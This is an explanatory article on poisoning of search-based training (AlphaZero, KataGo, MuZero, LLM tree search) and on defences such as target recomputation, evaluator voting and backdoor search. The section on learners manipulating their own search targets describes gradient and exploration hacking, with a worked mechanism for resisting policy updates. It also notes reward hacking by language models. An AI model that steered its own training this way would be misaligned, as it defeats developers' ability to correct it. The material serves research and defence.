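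If the trainer also discards every solution with a wrong final answer, the elaborate nonsense that got high scores from Skywork's scorer would almost never become training data. A false score could still cause harm in two ways. First, suppose a search produces eight solutions and three reach the right answer, one of them through the false rule about average speeds. If the scorer ranks that one highest and the trainer keeps only the top-ranked solution, the learner trains on the false rule. Second, the scorer could steer the search away from every good approach to a certain kind of problem. No solution would then pass the check, and the learner would get no examples of that kind. This resembles the hidden good move in the two-move example.

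The check also depends on having an answer to compare with. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Reasoning Path Refinement for Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries. Once the system is in use, nobody has supplied the correct query, so the search rewards agreement:

reward of a query = share of N sampled queries that return the same result

If six of ten sampled queries make the same mistake and return the same wrong list, while three return the right list, the wrong list gets a reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, so the search chooses the wrong one. The system uses this reward only to select an answer after training. Training on the selected queries would probably make the shared mistake more common in the next round of samples.

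A task such as writing has no result to compare. DeepSeek's developers used human annotation to create examples for tasks without a reliable check, and they trained reward models to judge qualities such as helpfulness. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, they used these preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

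## Could a learner manipulate its own search targets?

The language models drifted into empty answers because a faulty scorer rewarded them. More speculatively, a learner with aims of its own could distort its targets to stop training from changing those aims. AlphaZero's network would be able to do this because it supplies the priors and leaf evaluations that the search uses to compute the policy target. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published case of a learner deliberately doing this through a search, so the arguments on both sides are theoretical.

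### How it would work

Suppose a network assigns a high probability to a certain opening move for some reason unrelated to winning. Ordinary training should lower that probability once the search finds better moves. The network could prevent this by giving low values to the positions those moves lead to. The search would then return a policy target that matches the network's existing policy.

The policy term of AlphaZero's loss shows what the network would have to achieve. Such a network gives each move a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the policy term with respect to a move's raw score is

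p(a) − π(a)

which is the network's probability minus the search's. If the search returns the same probabilities that it received, the slope is zero for every move and the policy term doesn't change the network at all.

A network can make the search return its own move probabilities by valuing all moves equally. The PUCT scores then differ only in the exploration bonus, and the search evens out the bonuses by visiting each move roughly in proportion to its prior. In the two-move example, A is truly worth 0.6 and B 0.4. Suppose the network gives B a prior of 70 per cent. With accurate values, 100 simulations give B about 28 per cent of the visits, so training lowers its probability sharply. If the network values both moves at 0.5, B gets 70 per cent of the visits and the policy term leaves its probability unchanged.

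In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger coined the term "gradient hacking" for the broader idea of a model that acts to steer how training changes it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In Hubinger's best-known example, a model checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has, so any change to the objective would raise the loss.

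*Gradient hacking* (Ngo, 2022) doubts that this example works as described, but suggests that a model might steer its training in other ways. Ngo later reserved "gradient hacking" for influence on the weight updates themselves, and adopted "exploration hacking" for influence on which experience the learner collects. For example, a learner is exploration hacking if it knows of a rewarding action but never takes it, because the reward then cannot reinforce the action. "Credit hacking" covers both kinds of influence.

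Search targets don't fit neatly under either of the narrower terms. A false leaf evaluation affects which moves the program plays, and so its experience, but it also changes the training target for positions the program reaches.

### The case against

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a part of a network working against the loss would not last long under an ideal version of gradient descent. This version adjusts every weight at once, including those that make up the resisting part and connect it to the rest of the network. It follows the steepest way down, which leaves the resisting part no leeway to exploit. It keeps no memory, so a model can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. It also uses only the slope at the present weights, so a threat that takes effect only at more distant weights has no influence on the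 next step. Gradient descent would trigger the threat and then train away its effects.

A toy calculation suggests how far this argument reaches. Let h be the strength of an unwanted habit, which starts at 1 and adds 0.2h to the loss. A trap of strength s adds a penalty when the habit weakens:

loss = 0.2h + s(1 − h)²

Gradient descent adjusts both h and s. If s starts at 5 and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is 0.1, the habit first settles at 0.98, where the trap's pull balances the pressure to drop the habit. But the remaining penalty also pushes s down, very slowly at first. The habit takes roughly 42,000 steps to disappear, compared with 50 without the trap. The trap eventually fails, but it could outlast a short training run. Conjecture similarly allows that a gradient hacker might persist through a whole run in a region where the loss is nearly flat.

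This calculation starts with the trap already in place. Building one in a realistic network is much harder. Participants in an online discussion at EleutherAI, an open AI research group, tried to design one by hand. The group's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

In one proposed design, one part of the network did the official task, another pursued a hidden objective, and a mechanism spoilt the output whenever the hidden objective went unmet. The only way to lower the loss was supposed to be to get better at the hidden objective. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* explains that gradient descent can lower the loss more easily by making the hidden objective trivial or disabling the mechanism.

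The group considered several ways to protect these pieces. A stop-gradient, which passes numbers forward but blocks the training signal going back, could protect the definition of the objective. It can't protect the spoiling mechanism, because the training signal for the part pursuing the objective has to pass through that mechanism. Multiplying a piece's output by zero protects the piece completely but also removes its effect.

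Developers have had little success in making a model's weights resist change, even though they can change its training as well as its weights, which a model can't do from the inside. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* cites TAR, a method that optimises a language model so that its safeguards survive further training. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. This evidence is indirect, because TAR may be a poor method. It also concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies the examples and the model can't influence them.

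### What a search changes

Conjecture limits its argument to that kind of training and names reinforcement learning as an exception. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) makes a similar distinction. When the data is fixed, each possible setting of the weights has a fixed loss that the network can't change. In reinforcement learning, including self-play, the losses shift during training because the network's behaviour determines its later data.

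AlphaZero's trainer treats π and *z* as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Although π depends on the network's weights through hundreds of leaf evaluations, no gradient flows back through the search. The search therefore already acts as a stop-gradient, the kind of protection that the EleutherAI group struggled to produce inside a network. If a false leaf value spoils a policy target, the resulting policy update does not penalise the value estimate that caused the error.

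That leaves a fairly narrow gap in the counter-argument. The gradient omits the effect of a leaf evaluation on the target, but training can still correct the weights that produced the evaluation, because they also evaluate the positions that come up in games. If the network values both moves in the example at 0.5, game results push the two estimates towards 0.6 and 0.4 for as long as the program plays both moves. The missing gradient also means that training doesn't reward the network for a false value that protects its policy, so gradient descent wouldn't build such a strategy directly.

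To prevent game results from correcting its estimates, a learner would have to keep the program away from positions that contradict them. Suppose move A wins 60 per cent of the time, but the learner values it at 0.3 and gives it a prior of 1 per cent, while correctly valuing move B at 0.4. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 simulations never visit A. If the noise that AlphaZero adds at the root raises A's prior to 10 per cent, A gets about 4 visits. Early in the game, when the program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, it would then play A in about one game in 25, and the results would gradually reveal A's true win rate. Later in the game, when the program always plays the most-visited move, noise of this size would not change its choice.

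MuZero's learner has more influence over its targets in Atari games, where the policy and value targets both depend on its own estimates and only the observed rewards come from the environment.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that small searches add little new information to the policy targets when they mostly repeat the network's first preference. A developer who saves computing time by using such searches also gives the network more control over what it learns next.

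### Telling a strategy from a mistake

If a learner deliberately protected its policy, we would see false values, skewed visit counts and a policy that had stopped improving. Two ordinary faults can produce much the same signs.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) attributes persistent value overestimation in TD-MPC, the family of robot controllers that includes TD-MPC2, to a mismatch between the planner and the learned policy. The planner chooses the actions in the training data, but the system is trying to estimate the value of the learned policy, which chooses different actions. The resulting errors accumulate, and the planner amplifies them. The paper proposes keeping the learned policy closer to the behaviour in the data.

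The other is a self-confirming error, in which a false value keeps the learner away from the experience that would correct it. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) measured value errors in small games with known solutions. Their AlphaZero program learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly, yet it confidently predicted a loss in some positions that were wins. Its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited during training. The errors did not show up in match results because the program still played well when it searched.

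A similar pattern appears in robot control. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a version of TD-MPC2 that trained without its planner greatly underestimated its returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. It had apparently never tried the actions that led to higher returns. Training with the planner, which also tries many random action sequences, partly corrected the estimates.

The three explanations predict different results if a developer intervenes:

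| Explanation | Where the values are wrong | After many games started from those positions | If the network can tell that nobody is training on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overestimation | Where the search finds inflated values | Errors shrink if the value target uses real results | No change |
| Self-confirming error | Where games rarely go | Errors shrink, but may remain in similar positions | No change |
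| Deliberate strategy | Where true values would undo a particular habit | Errors shrink, but new ones appear that protect the same habit | Values become accurate |

Grupen and colleagues tried a version of the forced visits by starting training games from random legal positions, to see how low the value error could get if the program visited every position many times. They note that this doesn't scale to complex games. A developer of a larger system would have to pick the suspect positions, as KataGo's developer did with circular groups.

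New errors after such a repair are weak evidence of a strategy. KataGo kept misjudging other circular groups, and nothing suggests it did so on purpose. The errors would be stronger evidence if they appeared in quite different positions and still preserved the same habit.

A mismatch between a network's policy and its value estimate, such as picking the winning move while predicting a loss, isn't good evidence of concealment either. Grupen and colleagues found many such mismatches in ordinary AlphaZero networks. They attribute these to the loss function, which trains the policy and the value separately and never requires them to agree. They reduced the disagreement by up to 76 per cent with two changes to training. The program sometimes chose its moves from the value estimates alone, and it also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions where those estimates were least consistent.

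The best evidence that a network was deliberately manipulating its targets would be that its values became accurate whenever its outputs weren't used for training. AlphaZero's network couldn't behave this way, because its input describes only the game and not whether its output will be used for training. It would have to follow any strategy all the time, which could look the same from the outside as a self-confirming error. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to examine the network's internal calculations.

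A language model can receive information about its training in its prompt. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that language models deliberately made to resist reinforcement learning could do so by changing what they explored, apparently without a planner. A language model that both proposed and scored the steps in a tree search could have both this information and influence over its own search targets, but there seems to be no published test of such a system.

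## Defences that limit the spread

Developers can try to stop a false value during the search, in the training targets, while the network trains on those targets, or before the new network guides another search. Researchers built most of the defences below to speed up training or to stop other kinds of poisoning, and the experiments behind them don't test an attack through search results. This section therefore relies partly on arithmetic and argument to judge how well they would work against one.

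### Real results in the value target

A developer can train the value estimate towards the real result of the game *z*, towards the search's value *v*, or towards a mix of the two:

target = λz + (1 − λ)v

Suppose a network overrates a position by 0.3, the next search returns the whole of that error, and the network learns every target exactly. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − λ, so more weight on real results removes it faster. But real results are noisy. If the position is truly worth 0.4, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.49. With 50 games per round through the position, the trade-off looks like this:

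| Weight on real results (λ) | Error after one round | Error after five rounds | Long-run noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Equal weights do best here after five rounds, because by then they have removed nearly all of the error with little more than half the noise. Rare positions are harder to correct. If only two games per round pass through the position, the noise at λ = 1 is 0.35, which is larger than the error. The network also learns from similar positions, which helps, but an attacker would benefit from choosing positions with few similar ones.

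The table covers the case where the false value comes from the learner's own network. If a rented server instead adds 0.3 to the value in every round, the error in the value target never falls below 0.3 × (1 − λ), which is 0.15 with equal weights (λ = 0.5). With λ = 1 the value target is correct, but the policy target is still wrong.

One way KataGo makes more use of real game results is by playing more games with the same computing power. Wu had it run a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and store only the full searches for training. This averages 225 simulations per turn, which allows about 2.7 times as many games as a full search on every turn would allow. Without this change, KataGo took 37 per cent longer to reach the same strength.

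Second, the network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows where the mistake was, which the win-or-loss result alone doesn't. Removing these targets lengthened training by 65 per cent. Someone who falsified only the search's numbers couldn't change the targets directly. But they help only if games reach the misjudged positions, and KataGo misjudged circular groups despite having these targets.

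A game's result is also only real if the program plays the game out. AlphaZero and Leela Zero can resign in self-play when their value estimate is very low, so a false estimate can turn a won game into a recorded loss. KataGo doesn't resign in self-play. But if the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, KataGo searches less and gives the positions as little as a tenth of their normal weight in training. An extreme false estimate can therefore still reduce the weight of the positions that could correct it.

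A false value that hides a good move persists unless the program tries the move anyway. Wu describes two ways that KataGo tries unusual moves. In 2.5 per cent of positions, it tries an alternative move and searches the position that follows, but usually stops there and records the search's value instead of a game result. In 5 per cent of games, it picks between three and ten random moves early on, plays the one its network rates highest and finishes the game. Both methods were meant to add variety to the training games. Neither is much of a check on a false evaluator, because the first usually produces no real result and the second would seldom choose a move that the network underrates.

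### Pruning the policy target

Most of the moves that AlphaZero tries because of root noise are bad, but their visits still count towards the policy target. KataGo explores more than AlphaZero, then removes from the target the visits that served only for exploration.

It starts by giving every move that the search has tried at the root a minimum number of visits:

minimum visits = √(2 · P(a) · N)

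P(a) is the move's prior after the noise and N is the total number of visits. A move with a prior of 5 per cent gets at least eight visits in a search of 600. After the search, KataGo subtracts up to this minimum from the visits of each move other than the most-visited one, as long as that move's PUCT score stays below the most-visited move's. It also drops any move left with a single visit.

Suppose move A is worth 0.6 and has a prior of 95 per cent, while move C is worth 0.2 and has a prior of 5 per cent. With c = 1, KataGo's pruning step cuts C's visits from eight to two, which lowers C's share of the policy target from 1.3 per cent to 0.3. But if the evaluator overrates C at 0.7, C gets about 376 of the 600 visits and becomes the most-visited move, and KataGo removes almost nothing. The pruning step takes the search's final values as given and checks only whether the visits fit them,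 so it can't help when those values are wrong.

The minimum number of visits offers some protection against an isolated underestimate. In informal tests, Wu found that a good move could get such a poor first evaluation that the search never returned to it. Eight visits take the search beyond that first position. But if the evaluator undervalues every position that follows the move, all eight evaluations will be low, and pruning will then remove most of the evidence that the search tried it.

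These two techniques together are cheap and useful in ordinary training, which took 25 per cent longer without them.

### Recomputing a sample of the targets

A server could check uploaded targets by repeating the search for a random sample of each contributor's positions. If the contributor has falsified a share *f* of them, the chance of finding at least one false target in *m* checks is

1 − (1 − f)^m

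| Share of positions falsified | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures hold if the server chooses positions at random after the upload, the contributor has uploaded far more positions than the server checks, and the check detects every false target. If it detects only half of them, the server needs 598 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching a contributor who falsifies 1 per cent of their targets.

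The check must also pass honest work, which is difficult because two honest searches of the same position can differ due to the noise at the root, the timing of parallel threads or rounding on different graphics cards. If one honest target in a thousand failed, 299 checks would wrongly flag an honest contributor 26 per cent of the time. To reduce these errors, the client could upload the random numbers it used, and the server could ban people only after repeated failures.

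The extra computation seems manageable. In the week when KataGo received 23.7 million new rows, 299 checks for each of its 1,520 contributors would have required about 454,000 searches, less than 2 per cent of the total. But a contributor who falsified only one position in 10,000, always of the same rare kind, would probably escape detection. The server could instead concentrate on targets that differ most from the network's own policy, but many of those would be honest discoveries, which are the most useful data volunteers send.

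Rerunning a search on a trusted machine with the same network exposes a machine that falsifies its results, but not a corrupted network, because the rerun repeats the network's errors. A deeper search helps if it can reach a real result, or at least get past the misjudged positions. For example, it can catch KataGo's mistake of giving away two stones, but it often misses the capture of a circular group. If the evaluator is wrong throughout the tree, a longer search can make the training target worse.

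### Combining several evaluators

The server could also evaluate each leaf with more than one network. Suppose it has three, one of which an attacker controls. In the two-move example, where A is worth 0.6 and B 0.4, the share of visits that goes to the worse move B depends on how the search combines the three values:

| Value used at the leaf | B overrated by 0.3 | A underrated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
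| Average of the three | 29% | 29% |
| Lowest of the three | 18% | 71% |
| Middle of the three | 18% | 18% |

An unpoisoned search gives B 18 per cent. Taking the lowest value, a common form of pessimism, stops the attacker from promoting a bad move but lets one compromised network hide a good move. In AlphaZero's case, hiding a good move is the more durable attack. Taking the middle value resists both attacks as long as two of the three networks are sound. All three rules need three times as many evaluations, so the search can run only a third as many simulations with the same computing power.

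The bigger problem is that even "sound" networks can make the same errors. Averaging five networks reduces the typical error to 45 per cent of its original size if their errors are unrelated, but only to 92 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. It does not reduce an error that all five share. Several separately trained Go programs misjudged circular groups, so a vote among them could easily have been wrong. Training each network on separate data protects against someone who corrupts one dataset, but not against an error that self-play tends to produce in every run.

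KataGo averages the weights of its last four training snapshots. These come from a single run and largely the same data, so averaging smooths out random variation but leaves in place any false value estimate they share.

### Refreshing old targets

A stored target can remain in the training window after the fault that caused it is gone. In KataGo's original 19-day run, the trainer drew on a moving window that grew to about 22 million of the run's 241 million positions. At the average rate of production, a false target would have stayed in a window of that size for just under two days.

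MuZero Reanalyze draws 80 per cent of its policy targets from fresh searches of old positions. If developers repair a faulty evaluator, most of the policy targets therefore improve at once, even for games played before the repair. The extra searches require more computation.

Reanalyze can spread errors as fast as it corrects them. Suppose the stored games are sound, but the network's value estimates for a certain kind of position then become wrong. Without Reanalyze, about a tenth of the targets for such positions are false after new games have replaced a tenth of the store. With Reanalyze, about 80 per cent are false from the start, because the corrupted network relabels the sound games too. Developers could guard against this by keeping the original targets and comparing them with the new ones before training. A sudden change across many old positions would be a warning, although a real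 improvement can look the same.

Reanalyze also does not change the recorded rewards. If someone falsified those, every new search would use a world model trained on them.

### Training that allows for false rewards

A learner can sometimes work out what a reward attack must have changed. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts a target policy ahead of every other by a margin ε. The learner sees only the poisoned rewards, but because the attacker changes no more than necessary, a lead of exactly ε is evidence of the attack.

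Take a learner with a single choice between A, which truly pays 0.6, and B, which pays 0.4. The attacker wants B to win by 0.1. The smallest change lowers A to 0.45 and raises B to 0.55. A learner that knows the margin can tell that, if there was an attack, the true rewards were 0.45 + α for A and 0.55 − α for B, with α unknown but not negative. If it chooses A with probability q, its true average reward is

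0.45q + 0.55(1 − q) + α(2q − 1)

When q is below one half, a large enough α can make the result arbitrarily bad. When q is one half, α has no effect, and the learner gets 0.5 whatever the attacker did. So the safest policy is to choose between A and B by tossing a coin. This is better than the 0.4 an undefended learner would get from B, but worse than the 0.6 it would have got from A without an attack.

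In larger problems, the learner finds every single-state change to the target policy that scores exactly ε less than the target. It then picks the policy with the highest poisoned score among those whose score would not fall if any of the corresponding reward changes were undone. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its poisoned score, so the learner can calculate a lower bound on how well it will perform. On a chain of four states, the defended policy had a true score of 0.03, compared with 0.34 for the best policy.

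The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The learner must not underestimate the margin. If it assumes at most 0.05 in the example, it sees no trace of an attack and chooses B, exactly as the attacker wants.
- If nobody has attacked and B really does pay 0.55, a suspicious learner still tosses the coin and gives up 0.05.
- The attacker must economise. Someone who leaves A at 0.6 and simply raises B to 0.9 makes the coin-tossing policy look worth 0.75 when it is truly worth 0.5, and the floor is false.

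Random noise in the poisoned rewards also weakened the defence in simulations, because the gaps no longer matched exactly. A looser tolerance helped but could reduce performance when there was no noise.

A biased leaf evaluator meets none of these conditions. It changes no reward, its operator has no reason to keep the change small, and search values are noisy even without poisoning. The method also needs a complete table of states. AlphaZero uses approximations instead, and Banihashem and colleagues leave such learners to future work.

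### Training on separate shares of the data

Another approach assumes only a limit on how much data the attacker can change. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides a fixed set of recorded episodes into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. A hash function assigns each episode to a group based only on its content, so altering one episode can't change which groups the others belong to.

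If an attacker makes K changes to the dataset, they affect at most K policies. Each affected policy could switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The choice is therefore safe whenever the lead is greater than 2K. For example, if 34 of 50 policies vote for A and 16 vote for B, the lead is 18, so up to eight changes cannot alter the choice. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so an attacker could replace up to four episodes without altering the choice.

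The lead may be small at the moments that matter, such as when the ball reaches the paddle in Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also add up the votes over several recent steps, since in many tasks the right action changes little from one step to the next. In their tests, this could significantly increase the number of changes the vote tolerated. It would probably help little in Go, where the best move usually changes every turn. The researchers also calculate a guaranteed minimum for the total reward, though the exact minimum is computationally hard to find for this kind of vote.

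COPA is meant for learners that train on recorded rewards, but its counting argument doesn't depend on what an episode contains, so it would also apply to a fixed archive of games with search targets attached. The argument fails if the learner generates its next games itself and all 50 groups share them, because one corrupted policy that wins a few votes can then affect the data in every group. To keep the argument valid, each group would need its own self-play, with a fiftieth of the computing power.

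Four episodes are also very few compared with the millions that a volunteer uploads. A project could put all of an account's games in the same group instead of assigning each game separately, so that each malicious account corrupted only one policy. The vote in the example would then withstand eight such accounts, however many games they sent, though someone who could open nine might still get past it.

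The vote guarantees only that the poisoned data lead to the same action as the clean data would have. If clean self-play teaches all 50 policies to misjudge a ring of stones, the guarantee applies to the resulting mistake too.

### Testing a network before it generates data

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, adopted a new network only if it won more than 55 per cent of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and used each updated network for self-play immediately, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This saves time but lets a damaged network guide the next searches before anyone has checked it.

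KataGo's original run used a light version of the test, in which a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the old one. A network equal in strength to the old one passes about 53 per cent of the time. A network with a true win rate of 45 per cent passes about 9 per cent of the time, and if ten such networks were tested, the chance that at least one would pass is about 60 per cent, so the test reliably stops only large losses of strength.

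A 200-game test can barely detect a backdoor. If the trigger came up in one game in a thousand and always made the network lose, the network's chance of passing would fall from 53 to 52 per cent. A set of positions with known answers would be a much quicker and better test for particular faults, but somebody has to think of the positions first.

When a test fails late, developers can go back to a stored network, but the training window may still hold games from the bad period, and the restored network would learn from them. Developers have to discard those games or recompute their targets with the restored network. Recomputing keeps the volunteers' work but leaves false results and rewards in place. Going back can also lose a lot of training. If developers had found a fault in KataGo's 19-day run five days after the fault began, returning to a clean version would have lost about a quarter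 of the run.

### Searching for backdoors

A developer can search for a backdoor trigger rather than wait for one to turn up in a test match. *Plan2Cleanse* does this by running tree search on the finished policy. In a two-agent game, the search controls the opponent and looks for sequences of moves that make the policy do as badly as possible. The method needs a simulator but not the policy's weights, and it can be used whether the backdoor got in through the training data, the code or a planner.

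The experiments used backdoors planted in simulated robots (a humanoid and a four-legged "ant") that race each other to a goal, and in a controller for a mobile phone network. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to look for triggers.

| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
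|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Phone network, most responsive backdoors | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Phone network, least responsive backdoors | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The tree search reportedly found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. But a failed search doesn't show that a policy is clean, because a tree search can miss a rare trigger sequence.

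Plan2Cleanse can also limit the damage while the agent is running. When the opponent does something close to a known trigger, a short search compares the policy's intended action with slight variations of it and picks the one with the best simulated outcome, without changing the policy's weights. With triggers present, the humanoid's win rate rose from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. A humanoid without a backdoor won only 47.0 per cent, so some of the improvement probably comes from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. For the ant, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for PolicyCleanse, which retrains the policy. In the video game Pong, where the trigger was a small patch on the screen, the average score rose from 0.03 to 0.95 out of 1.

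Correcting one action takes about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots and far fewer for the phone network. A correction for the phone network took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for that task.

Both halves of the method rely on the simulator. Detection still worked when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards or gave a reward only at the end of the race, but they did not test a manipulated simulator. A simulator that scored the policy's failures as successes would hide the trigger from the search. During a race, it could make a harmful action look like the best correction.

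The researchers suggest that the results of these corrective searches could also serve as training signals, as in AlphaZero, which might permanently remove the backdoor from the weights. They leave this to future work. Training the learner this way would make the defence another planner that it imitates, so anyone who controlled the planner's simulator could poison the learner.
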